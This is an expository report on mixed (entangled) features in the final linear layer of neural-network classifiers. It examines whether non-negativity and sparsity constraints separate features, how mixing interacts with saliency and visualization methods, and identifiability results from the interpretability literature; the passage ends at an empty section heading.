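# Mixed features in neural-network decision layers, and whether non-negativity and sparsity separate them

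## The last layer of a classifier and what it means to mix features

A neural-network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of those features. Because the last layer is so simple, people who want to know why a network classified an image as a husky rather than a wolf often start by finding which features contributed most to the score, then try to work out what each one detects. This works well if each feature detects one thing and only a few features contribute to the score, but neither condition is guaranteed in a trained network. Some researchers have proposed restoring both conditions by forbidding negative weights in the last layer or by forcing most of its weights to zero.

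### The decision layer

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, describe a network as a feature extractor followed by a linear "decision layer". Write $z_1, \dots, z_D$ for the features that the extractor computes from an input. The decision layer holds a weight $w_{ci}$ for every pair of a class $c$ and a feature $i$, and a constant $b_c$ for every class, the bias. The score of class $c$, its logit, is

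$$s_c = b_c + \sum_{i=1}^{D} w_{ci}\, z_i .$$

Wong and colleagues study a network on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network has 2,048 features, so its last layer alone has about two million weights.

Each term $w_{ci} z_i$, the activation of a feature times its weight, is that feature's contribution to the logit. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, get the same quantity by setting only that weight to zero and measuring the change in the logit. The contributions and the bias add up exactly to the logit. A contribution does not identify which part of the input made $z_i$ large.

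A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{s_{c'}}} .$$

If every logit rises by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, because the common factor cancels between numerator and denominator. Only differences between logits matter. A feature with the same weight for all classes can therefore contribute heavily to every logit without affecting the decision. In a choice between husky and wolf, feature $i$ contributes $(w_{\text{husky},i} - w_{\text{wolf},i})\, z_i$ to the difference between the two logits.

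### Mixed features and dense decisions

The literature uses "entangled" for two conditions, the first of which is a property of a single feature. A factor is any property of the input that varies in the data, such as fur or snow. A feature is entangled, or mixed, if it responds to several unrelated factors, and disentangled if it responds to at most one. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) introduced the related term "multifaceted" for neurons that fire for many different types of feature. Its example is the output unit for grocery stores, which has to fire for both rows of produce and a storefront. This is fairly harmless, since a good grocery store detector should respond to either view. It becomes a problem when a unit responds to unrelated things, such as an animal's coat and the ground it stands on.

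The other condition is a property of the decision, which may use many features at once. In a dense decision layer, nearly all the weights are non-zero, so every ImageNet class uses nearly all 2,048 features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that nobody can follow a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to it, even if they can inspect every weight.

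A count of non-zero weights may overstate the problem, though. Xu and Yang found that a few large contributions dominated the predictions of a small image classifier with ten classes. They regard this concentration as a weakness because an unfamiliar image that triggers one of the dominant weights gets a confident wrong label. Their training method caps large contributions so that the decision spreads over more features. A designer worried about unfamiliar inputs may therefore want each decision to use more features, although a reader of explanations wants fewer.

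Hu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer*, use "entangled" in both ways and link the two, suggesting that dense features and weights lead to multifaceted explanations. Logically, neither condition implies the other. A layer could combine a thousand features per class, which would be tedious to read, even if each feature tracked exactly one factor. A layer could also use a single feature per class that responds to both fur and snow.

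### Fur and snow

Suppose that images vary in only two factors, the amount of fur and the amount of snow, and that the extractor computes

$$z_1 = \text{fur} + \text{snow}, \qquad z_2 = \text{snow}.$$

Suppose also that the husky logit has weight $1$ on $z_1$, weight $-1$ on $z_2$ and no bias. Then it equals $z_1 - z_2 = \text{fur}$.

| Fur | Snow | Contribution of $z_1$ | Contribution of $z_2$ | Husky logit |
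|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The feature $z_1$ is mixed, but the amount of snow does not change the logit. For the image with fur 1 and snow 2, the largest contributor is $z_1$, which contributes 3, and 2 of that comes from snow.

Researchers mostly use heatmaps to find out what in an image drives a feature or a score. The saliency map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) shows the magnitude of the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. Small changes to the brightest pixels would change the score most.

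LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, explains a classifier's output without access to the network's internals. It divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random sets of patches, and records the classifier's output for each altered copy. It then fits a linear model with few non-zero weights to those outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The linear model's weights are the explanation. For text, LIME removes words instead of greying out patches.

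Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, describe a heatmap that follows directly from the contributions. In the networks they use, each feature is a sum over image positions, $z_i = \sum_{x,y} f_i(x,y)$, so its contribution splits over positions too. The map for a class is

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_i w_{ci}\, f_i(x,y),$$

and its values add up to the logit, apart from the bias.

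The same techniques can explain a whole class score or a single feature. Wong and colleagues apply LIME to single features, using the inputs that activate each feature most, and Hu and colleagues apply it to the most active feature of each image. In the fur-and-snow example, the map of $z_1$ alone assigns one unit to the animal's coat and two to the snow. The map of $z_2$, multiplied by its weight of $-1$, assigns minus two to the snow. Adding the maps, as Zhou and colleagues do, cancels the snow. The map of the whole logit is therefore correct here, while the map of its largest contributor, $z_1$, highlights the snow even though the decision does not depend on it.

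Adding the maps helps only because both features detect the snow from the same pixels. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and also uses a noise probe from an unaffected region. Common explanation methods may then highlight both regions. The algebra is the same as for fur and snow. One measurement is signal plus disturbance, the other is the disturbance alone, and the weights are $1$ and $-1$. Statisticians call the second measurement a suppressor, a variable that has no relation to the class but improves the prediction by removing the disturbance from another variable. Snow is a suppressor in the example if it is equally common in photographs with and without huskies.

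A layer that subtracts $z_2$ from $z_1$ may simply be well trained. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the best possible classifier for a two-feature problem with Gaussian noise. That classifier gives the suppressor a non-zero weight whenever the noise in the two features is correlated.

In other cases, snow does mislead the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad husky-or-wolf classifier on 20 images, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Snow is a confounder here because it correlates with the label in the training data and the classifier relies on it. A heatmap that highlights the snow is correct for that classifier but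 misleading for $z_1 - z_2$, and a reader can't distinguish the two cases from the heatmap alone.

### Sums that cannot cancel

The example is awkward because it has a contribution of 3 but a logit of only 1. If no contribution could be negative, none could exceed the logit (leaving the bias aside), and a reader who found a large one would know that no other contribution cancels it. This is why many people think non-negative sums are easier to interpret.

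The idea predates modern deep networks. In 1999 Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung applied non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels. They made the photographs the columns of a matrix $V$ and approximated $V$ by a product $WH$ of two smaller matrices with no negative entries. The 49 columns of $W$ are basis images, and each column of $H$ lists how much of each basis image goes into one face.

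For comparison, they ran principal components analysis, an older method that has the same product form but allows entries of either sign. Its basis images look like whole faces, some of them distorted, and it builds each actual face by adding and subtracting them in complicated combinations. The NMF basis images were local, showing mouths, noses and other parts of a face in various positions. Intuitively, if an NMF basis image adds intensity where a face has none, no other basis image can subtract it, so the fit is better when each one covers only pixels that tend to be active together. Many entries then end up at or near zero, so sparsity is a by-product. NMF also worked on encyclopedia articles, with word counts in place of pixels. It put the word "lead" into two topics, one with "copper" and "steel" and one with "rules" and "law".

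Lee and Seung did not claim that non-negativity is sufficient by itself. They expected objects seen from very different viewpoints, or with many movable parts, to need models with several layers. Animals have many movable parts, and ordinary photographs show them from very different viewpoints.

A decision layer has the same algebraic form as NMF, because multiplying a matrix of features from many images by a matrix of weights gives the logits, up to the biases. Hu and colleagues build on this similarity when they claim that non-negativity and sparsity disentangle a network's decisions. However, the features in a decision layer have much more freedom than Lee and Seung's factors, because the layer only has to get the class scores right, while those factors had to reproduce every pixel of every face.

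### Four constraints

"Non-negative" and "sparse" can each describe the features or the weights, which gives four constraints that are easy to confuse. The last two rows of the table are for a fur-and-snow layer with a thousand additional features, all of which are zero on the image and have zero weight for husky.

| Constraint | Requirement | Fur-and-snow layer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative features | $z_i \ge 0$ for every input | Holds |
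| Non-negative weights | $w_{ci} \ge 0$ for every class | Fails, since $z_2$ has weight $-1$ |
| Sparse activations | Few $z_i$ are non-zero for any one input | Holds for this image |
| Sparse weights | Few $w_{ci}$ are non-zero for each class | Holds for husky |

Many networks already have non-negative features because they apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, just before the last layer. Non-negativity alone does not prevent mixing, since $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both non-negative and $z_1$ is still mixed, with the subtraction coming from the weights.

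Sparse weights and sparse features both shorten the list of contributions, because each contribution is a weight times a feature and is zero when either one is. Wong and colleagues refit the last layer with sparse weights and keep the features as they were, which changes which features a class uses but not what any feature responds to. Sparse weights can even do harm. If the husky logit may use only one of the two features, it has to use $z_1$, the only one that carries any information about fur. The layer is then easier to read, but its decision depends on snow, because the logit is 3 with two units of snow and 1 without.

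Non-negative weights would forbid $z_1 - z_2$, but only within a single logit. If we add a second class, wolf, whose logit is always 0, we can then add $z_2$ to both logits without changing the softmax output. Husky now has the logit $z_1$ and wolf has the logit $z_2$. For the image with fur 1 and snow 2, the logits change from 1 and 0 to 3 and 2, and the probability of husky stays at about 73%. No weight is negative, each class uses one feature, and only two features are active. All four constraints hold on this image, but $z_1$ still responds to both fur and snow, and the subtraction now happens when softmax compares the two classes. Training under the constraints might well avoid such a layer, but the constraints do not rule it out, so a guarantee that they separate features needs a further assumption about the data or the training.

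## How mixed features mislead explanations

A localized explanation covers one prediction or one feature, usually with a heatmap or a picture of what activates the feature. A misleading explanation may be due to mixed features in the network or to a faulty explanation method, and the picture can look much the same either way. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relies too heavily on pictures that match people's intuitions. They want researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute, and to check whether a result comes from the method or from the network. Much of the evidence cited against localized explanations predates this advice or doesn't follow it, so it is often unclear how far mixed features are to blame.

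### Neurons with several triggers

To find out what a neuron detects, researchers often use feature visualization, which synthesizes an image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible. An algorithm starts from a random image, computes how each pixel affects the activation, and adjusts the pixels step by step, with penalties that keep the image looking natural. If the neuron responds to several kinds of image, the result may show only one of them or blend fragments of several.

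*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune) ran the search from several starting points instead. It used a close variant of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012. For each class, it divided the roughly 1,300 training images into ten clusters by their activations in a late layer, then started one search from the average of the 15 images nearest each cluster's centre. The output unit for bell peppers gave separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers, and the one for movie theatres gave both rows of seats and a facade at night. The earlier pictures were blended mostly because the method assumed one kind of image per neuron.

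The hidden layers are a better place to look for harmful mixing, especially the seventh, which feeds the decision layer. The three researchers often found neurons there that seemed to combine very different concepts. Their main example was a sixth-layer neuron whose picture looked like a turtle merged with a scuba diver. The 15 images that activated this neuron most included turtles and divers but also whales and sharks, so it may just detect things underwater. The researchers suggested that the neuron might really combine several concepts, or that their clusters might have been impure, in which case each search started from a mixture. They tried two other methods that trace an activation back to pixels, but neither settled the question. Hu and colleagues cite this work for the claim that neurons in well-trained networks respond to multiple unrelated features, but the work did not establish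 that.

In *SPADE*, Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023) cite a clearer case from a 2017 study by Olah and colleagues, in which a neuron responds equally to car shields and cat paws. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also built a toy problem to show how a visualization can hide a trigger. Points in a plane belong to the positive class if they lie inside either of two separate circles, one larger than the other. The team trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons to nearly 100% accuracy and searched for the input that most activates its output. The search always ended near the centre of the larger circle, so someone relying on the visualization would never learn about the smaller one.

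Pictures of this kind can also fail when a neuron has only one trigger. Leavitt and Morcos describe Ferenc Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to images of random noise, but for which the search may find a plain grey square as the "optimal" input. A clear trigger also doesn't mean that the network depends on the neuron. Leavitt and Morcos report that when other researchers removed a well-known neuron that tracks the sentiment of a text, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

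Leavitt and Morcos also cite their earlier experiments on class selectivity, a measure of how much a neuron's activation varies between classes. When they penalized selectivity during training, the networks still performed well, and some improved. This is limited evidence about mixing, because a neuron that responds only to fur fires for every furry animal and can therefore have low class selectivity even though it is perfectly disentangled.

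### Maps that barely depend on the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a heatmap can't explain what a network has learned if it stays the same after the learning is undone. They first replaced the weights with random numbers, step by step from the output to the input, which took 17 steps for the ImageNet classifier Inception v3. After each step they compared the new heatmap with the original, for instance by the rank correlation between pixel values. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained small networks on pictures of digits and clothing until the networks had memorized over 95% of the shuffled labels. They compared these networks' heatmaps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

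The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. Simonyan and colleagues use the plain gradient for their saliency maps, while GradCAM weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by gradients. Guided backpropagation failed. It also computes a gradient, but it discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels, and its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps, also failed.

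The results were less clear for integrated gradients and for the product of gradient and input. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, yet the outline of the bird in the test image remained visible. Adebayo and colleagues explain that both methods multiply by the input, and the input's structure dominates the picture. They also showed that a simple edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures similar to those from some of the methods they tested.

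Mixed features can't explain these failures, because a random network has learned no features. Hu and colleagues cite this study shortly before calling multifaceted neurons a major confounder for interpretability, but the study is evidence about explanation methods rather than mixed features.

A faulty method and a mixed feature can still combine to produce an error, as the fur-and-snow example shows. One extra unit of snow raises both $z_1$ and $z_2$ by one, and the husky logit is $z_1 - z_2$, so its gradient with respect to snow is $1 - 1 = 0$. If each feature comes out of a ReLU, guided backpropagation discards the $-1$ and keeps the $1$, so its map shows snow as important as fur. If $z_1$ responded to fur alone, the same method would show no snow. The plain gradient is correct in both cases. Either a better method or a better feature would fix this map, so neither fault is the sole cause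 of the error.

Later work also made the verdict on guided backpropagation less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of the weight-randomization tests depends on the images. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed on custom tasks in which the input contains several objects and only one determines the label, so these results give no reason to prefer either method.

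*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied Adebayo and colleagues' procedure to HiT, a transformer-based classifier that processes an image as a set of patches. Randomizing all of HiT's blocks changed the heatmaps greatly, so its maps depend on its learned weights and avoid one of the faults found in 2018. The check doesn't show whether the features behind those maps are mixed.

### Inputs that cancel noise

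An explanation can also mislead even when the method reports the weights correctly, because a large weight may belong to a suppressor, like the noise probe in the epilepsy example. Wilming and colleagues build on Haufe and colleagues' 2014 construction of suppressors.

In the fur-and-snow example, the best weight for the suppressor depends on how accurately it measures snow. Suppose that huskies have more fur than wolves on average, that snow is equally common in photographs of both, and that fur and snow vary independently within each class. The first feature is $z_1 = \text{fur} + \text{snow}$, as before, but let the second measure snow imperfectly, so that $z_2 = \text{snow} + \text{error}$. If the amount of snow has variance $\sigma^2$, the error is independent of everything else with variance $\delta^2$, and all the variation is Gaussian, the best weights for telling the two classes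 apart satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \delta^2}.$$

Without measurement error, the ratio is $-1$, which gives the layer $z_1 - z_2$. The second feature has the same average for huskies and wolves, but its weight has the same magnitude as the first feature's. If the error varies as much as the snow does, the ratio is $-\tfrac12$ and half of the snow stays in the logit. A heatmap that highlights some snow would then be correct.

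The feature that looks suspicious here, $z_2$, is disentangled, since it responds only to snow. Its best weight is nonzero only because $z_1$ responds to snow as well as fur. An explanation that lists $z_2$ as important doesn't show this. A designer who removed $z_2$ to stop the classifier from using snow would instead make it depend on snow, because only $z_1$ would be left.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that many popular explanation methods performed poorly on a benchmark of artificial linear data because they marked suppressors as important. Wilming and colleagues later derived the importance scores of several methods mathematically and found the same problem, which keeping only the highest-ranked features generally doesn't solve. In the fur-and-snow layer without measurement error, for example, the two weights are equally large,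 so a ranking by weight can't put the suppressor last. These studies examine mixing in the data, so they don't show how often trained networks create suppressors among their own features.

Whether the methods are at fault depends on what "important" means. The benchmark counts a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the label, and by that standard any method that reports $z_2$ as important is wrong. But $z_2$ affects the output, because raising it alone lowers the husky logit, so a method meant only to describe the model is right to report it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that when an explanation gives high importance to a protected attribute, the model may be using it only to remove its influence from other variables, not to predict the label.

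Something similar may have happened in a real language model. Wong and colleagues looked at the three features with the highest weights for positive sentiment in a dense decision layer, and found that words with a negative meaning activated the second. This feature might offset another that reacts too strongly to the same words, or it might be mixed and also respond to something else, and the displayed words are consistent with both explanations.

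### Two body parts in one map

In *Less is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) give an example of apparent mixing in ordinary photographs. They trained a ResNet-34, a common image classifier, to recognize 200 bird species. In 300 photographs of five species that people often confuse, a hired annotator outlined the two to four marks that experts use to identify each species.

The researchers then computed a separate heatmap for each of the 300 neurons most relevant to a species, and used non-negative matrix factorization to compress the 300 heatmaps of each photograph into ten. To match the ten maps across photographs, they compared each map with the heatmaps of the original neurons and clustered the maps with similar patterns. In one cluster for the white-crowned sparrow, the maps consistently covered both the orange beak and the black-striped crown, which the experts treat as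 separate marks. For the Bohemian waxwing, by contrast, each of the two white wing stripes got its own map, although the experts treat them as one mark.

Kondapaneni and colleagues say only that the maps suggest the network encodes beak and crown together, and they acknowledge that the factorization itself may merge or split features. They used ten maps to keep the explanation short, but beak and crown might separate in a larger set. For most species, the match with the experts' marks improved as they increased the number of maps to 25, then got worse.

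Even if the network does encode the beak and crown together, this is a mild form of mixing. The two parts are close together on the head, usually appear in the same photographs, and indicate the same species. The network was trained only on species labels, and separating the two parts would have helped little in predicting them. Editing the photographs to change only the beak would show whether the same neurons respond to both parts, which comparing heatmaps with outlines can't establish.

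### Pruning the network before explaining it

SPADE comes closest to treating mixing as the cause and trying to remove it. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues leave the original classifier unchanged and make a pruned copy for each image they want to explain. They first create many variants of the image by cropping it, changing its colours and masking parts of it. They run these through the network and record the inputs $X_i$ and outputs $Y_i$ of every layer $i$. Then they choose new weights for each layer, allowing at most $k_i$ of them to be non-zero, so that its outputs change as little as possible:

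$$\tilde W_i = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{\|W\|_0 \le k_i} \| W X_i - Y_i \|_2^2 .$$

Finally, they apply an ordinary explanation method to the pruned copy. They hope that pruning removes the connections for triggers absent from the image. If a neuron responds to both cars and cats and the image shows a cat, pruning should keep the cat connections and remove the car connections.

To test the heatmaps against a known answer, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with small emoji patches pasted in. They changed the labels to match, so that each patch triggered a chosen class. A good heatmap should rank the patch's pixels above all others in the photograph. The scores below are percentages averaged over 111 test images, where 100 means a perfect ranking and 50 means chance. The middle column is for a network with a sparse decision layer, built with the method of Wong and colleagues.

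| Explanation method | Original network | Sparse decision layer | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 87.87 | 88.05 | 96.21 |
| Guided backpropagation | 95.73 | 95.82 | 97.08 |
| LIME | 90.69 | 91.83 | 95.47 |
| Occlusion | 88.29 | 87.84 | 95.40 |
| Average of ten methods | 91.01 | 91.50 | 96.55 |

All ten methods improved with SPADE, whereas the sparse decision layer barely helped, perhaps because it leaves the features unchanged. Average gains were smaller on two other image classifiers, at 2.90 points on MobileNet-V2 and 3.99 on the newer ConvNext-T. Guided backpropagation beat the plain gradient on this test, although it failed the randomization tests that the gradient passed. Emojis have sharp edges, so the test may favour methods that resemble edge detectors.

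To test the heatmaps on ordinary photographs without patches, the researchers added pixels to a blank image in the order given by each heatmap and tracked the original network's confidence. A faster version of SPADE raised the average score from 44.18 to 47.20, but LIME's score fell from 73.19 to 65.42. The large gains on patched images may therefore be a poor guide to results on images whose evidence is more spread out.

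They also tested feature visualizations with 24 volunteers. They used Score-CAM, another heatmap method, on the original network to mark one region for the correct class and one for the predicted class in each of 100 misclassified photographs. The volunteers saw the visualization of one of these classes, without its name, and chose the region that it matched. Their choice agreed with Score-CAM in 69.8% of tasks with SPADE and 56.7% without. More than half of that gain came from a drop in undecided answers, from 22.9% to 12.6%. When volunteers did choose a region, agreement rose from 73.6% to 79.9%. These figures measure agreement with another heatmap, which is not quite the same as being right about the network.

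The researchers conjecture that SPADE works by separating mixed neurons, and say that this needs more evidence. The occlusion result gives a reason to doubt it. Occlusion covers parts of an image and records how the output changes, so mixing that leaves the outputs unchanged can't affect its map. Occlusion's score rose from 88.29 to 95.40 because the pruned copy gives different outputs for covered images. Some of the "errors" in the original map may have correctly shown that the original network responds to more than the emoji.

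One could measure the effect of mixing directly, at least in the decision layer, by replacing the features with known mixtures of themselves and adjusting the weights so that every logit stays the same for every input. Any change in an explanation would be due to mixing alone. Leavitt and Morcos list a related requirement for heatmaps, that two networks with identical outputs should get identical maps, and report that many methods violate it. Maps of the plain gradient of a logit would necessarily stay the same, while pictures and heatmaps of single features could change a great deal. The studies above don't include such a comparison, so they show many ways explanations mislead but not how much of the error comes from mixed features.

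## Why training leaves features mixed

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p_c$ for the correct class $c$. This loss depends on the features only through the logits. If mixtures replace the features and the weights compensate, the loss stays the same, so training doesn't remove the mixing. Researchers have also proposed two possible causes of mixing. A network may have more factors to store than features to store them in, or its random starting weights may happen to tie unrelated factors to the same feature.

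### Many features for the same logits

Write the features as a column $z$ and the weights as a matrix $W$ with one row per class, so that the logits are $s = Wz + b$. Let $A$ be any invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix $A^{-1}$ undoes its effect. Replace the features by $Az$ and the weights by $WA^{-1}$. Then

$$(WA^{-1})(Az) + b = Wz + b = s .$$

The logits are the same for every input, and so are the probabilities, the loss and the accuracy. For fur and snow, start with one feature for each factor and give husky the weights $1$ and $0$. Now take

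$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new features are $\text{fur} + \text{snow}$ and $\text{snow}$, and the new husky weights are $1$ and $-1$. This is the mixed layer from the start of the report, and it has the same loss as the unmixed layer on any set of labelled images. The only matrices that keep unmixed features unmixed are those that only reorder and rescale them, a tiny fraction of all invertible matrices. Unless something else in the training favours unmixed features, it would produce them only by coincidence.

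The argument assumes that the feature extractor can compute $Az$. It can if its last step is linear, because that step's weights can absorb $A$. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Multiplying the embeddings by a random matrix and the next weights by its inverse gives a model that behaves identically but has completely different coordinates, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. A ReLU changes this because it acts on each coordinate separately. The paper says that a layer with a ReLU has a "privileged basis", which may encourage factors to line up with single features but doesn't guarantee it.

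### What penalties and ReLUs rule out

Training often includes a penalty on large numbers. Suppose that the penalty is the average squared length of the feature vector plus the sum of the squared weights. After the change of basis it equals

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Az\|^2 + \|WA^{-1}\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(G\,\Sigma) + \operatorname{tr}(G^{-1}\,W^\top W), \qquad G = A^\top A,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs, $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$, and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The penalty depends on $A$ only through $G$. If no combination of the features is always zero, and every direction in feature space affects some logit, exactly one $G$ makes the penalty smallest. But many matrices $A$ share that $G$, because $RA$ gives the same $G$ as $A$ whenever $R^\top R = I$. Such an $R$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The penalties therefore settle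 everything about $A$ except a rotation.

We can show this in numbers by adding a class called ski slope, whose logit is the amount of snow. The table uses an image with fur 1 and snow 2 to compare three pairs of features that give the same logits.

| Features | Values | Sum of squared features | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur; snow | 1; 2 | 5 | 2 |
| fur + snow; snow | 3; 2 | 13 | 3 |
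| (fur + snow)/√2; (snow − fur)/√2 | 2.12; 0.71 | 5 | 2 |

The penalties are higher for the pair in the middle row, but equal for the unmixed pair and the last pair. The last pair is the unmixed pair rotated by 45 degrees, so both of its features respond to both factors. Ordinary weight decay penalizes the squared weights of every layer instead of the features, but if the extractor's last step is linear, the same algebra applies to that step's weights. A penalty on absolute values does change under rotation, but it doesn't always favour unmixed features. For the image in the table, rotating the features lowers the sum of their absolute values from 3 to 2.83.

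Rotations also survive in contrastive learning, which trains a feature extractor without labels. The training makes the features of two altered copies of an image similar, and those of different images dissimilar. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, prove that if an unconstrained loss uses only the pairwise similarities $f(x)^\top f(x')$, any rotation of an optimal solution is also optimal. The proof takes one line:

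$$(Rf(x))^\top (Rf(x')) = f(x)^\top R^\top R\, f(x') = f(x)^\top f(x') .$$

No decision layer follows that could undo a general $A$, so training leaves only the rotation of the features undetermined from the start. In a network trained this way on small photographs, Wang and colleagues found that the images that most activated a single feature often came from very different classes, such as deer and airplanes. Arbitrary rotation would produce this pattern, but the images alone don't show that it is the cause.

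A ReLU just before the decision layer rules out any rotation that would make a feature negative. Wang and colleagues give the example of two inputs with features $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, say a husky without snow and a slope without animals. Any rotation that does more than reorder the features makes one of these four numbers negative. The restriction is weaker if the factors always occur together. If every image had between half and twice as much snow as fur, rotating the two features by up to 26 degrees in either direction would keep both positive.

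Mixtures that aren't rotations may also pass through a ReLU. Any $A$ without negative entries keeps non-negative features non-negative, as in the fur-and-snow layer.

Standard ResNets are free to mix concepts even though their features are never negative. The features are non-negative because the last block ends in a ReLU and the network averages that block's outputs over image positions. The ResNet bird classifier of Kondapaneni and colleagues may still have mixed beak and crown. Elhage and colleagues report that, more generally, neurons often respond to several unrelated things even in layers with a privileged basis. A method that relies on non-negativity therefore has to add something a ResNet lacks, such as non-negative weights or a different loss.

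### Recovery up to a linear map

The change of basis shows that a classifier's predictions leave its features undetermined up to an invertible matrix. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that under one condition nothing else is undetermined. Take two networks with $D$ features each that give the same probabilities for every input. Let the first have features $z$ and weight vectors $w_c$, and the second $z'$ and $w'_c$. The logarithm of the ratio of two class probabilities is the difference between their logits, so for any classes $a$ and $b$, leaving biases aside,

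$$(w'_a - w'_b)^\top z' = (w_a - w_b)^\top z .$$

We can write this equation for $D$ pairs of classes and stack the differences as the rows of two square matrices, $L'$ and $L$, which gives $L'z' = Lz$. If both matrices are invertible, then $z' = L'^{-1}L\,z$, where $L'^{-1}L$ is the same for every input.

The condition requires the $D$ weight differences to be linearly independent, which takes at least $D + 1$ classes. An ImageNet classifier with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes doesn't meet it. Its weight differences span at most 999 dimensions, so its features could vary in any way, even non-linearly, in the remaining dimensions (at least 1,049) without changing the predicted probabilities. A penalty on the features would shrink this unused variation, but the classification loss doesn't.

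Roeder and colleagues tested the result on an artificial problem with 18 classes and two features. They trained two networks from different random starting weights and measured how well the best linear map matched their features. After about 4,000 training steps, the match was almost perfect. They also compared four sizes of the language model GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. After a linear map, the features just before the last linear layer were more alike across models than those from three earlier layers. Both experiments compared networks with each other, so they don't show whether any network's features match factors in the world.

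Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove that a network's features are a linear function of the true factors behind the data, under strong assumptions about how the data are generated. The true factors form a vector $u$ of length one. Each class $c$ has a central vector $v_c$, also of length one, and the factors of its members cluster around it with a density proportional to $e^{\kappa v_c^\top u}$, where a larger $\kappa$ means tighter clusters. The centres must be numerous and well spread out, and different values of $u$ must produce different inputs. They also assume that the network has as many features as there are factors and that training reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy.

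Bayes' rule shows why. If all classes are equally common, the probability of class $c$ given the factors is

$$p(c \mid u) = \frac{e^{\kappa v_c^\top u}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\kappa v_{c'}^\top u}} ,$$

which is the softmax of logits that are linear in $u$. The true factors, with weights $\kappa v_c$, would therefore make a perfect decision layer. A network that reaches the lowest loss gives the same probabilities, and subtracting logits as before ties its features to $u$ by a matrix.

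In simulations with 100 classes, a linear map from the learned features explained 99.8% of the variation in the true factors when there were five, but only 82.1% when there were 20. With five factors and much tighter clusters, it explained 65.5%. Reizinger and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with 512 features on computer-made pictures of simple objects. The network had to predict only the object's category, yet a linear readout of its features had a correlation of 0.99 with the object's size, compared with 0.21 for a readout of the raw pixels. For photographs of real objects, the correlation with vertical position was 0.71. On ImageNet photographs, a linear readout usually beat chance at predicting properties that human annotators had marked. Some of these properties, such as darkness, could also be read from the pixels or from an untrained network.

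These results support the claim that training makes factors linearly available. They provide little evidence about mixing, since a readout can combine all 512 features to find an object's size even if every feature is mixed. Separating the factors requires more information than class labels provide. Chen, Horwood and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations*, prove a similar result for networks that predict several numerical quantities at once. Such a network recovers the factors up to an invertible linear map if there are at least as many independent tasks as factors. They then show that the factors can be recovered up to order and scale by assuming that different factors cause the target in different tasks.

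Whether a neuron is mixed also depends on what we call a factor. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) studies small networks that sort points $(x, y)$ into four quadrants. A neuron that computes $\operatorname{ReLU}(x + y)$ is mixed if the factors are $x$ and $y$, but unmixed if they are $x + y$ and $x - y$. The theorem of Reizinger and colleagues doesn't determine which factors to use, because its assumptions still hold if we rotate the factors and the class centres together.

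### More factors than features

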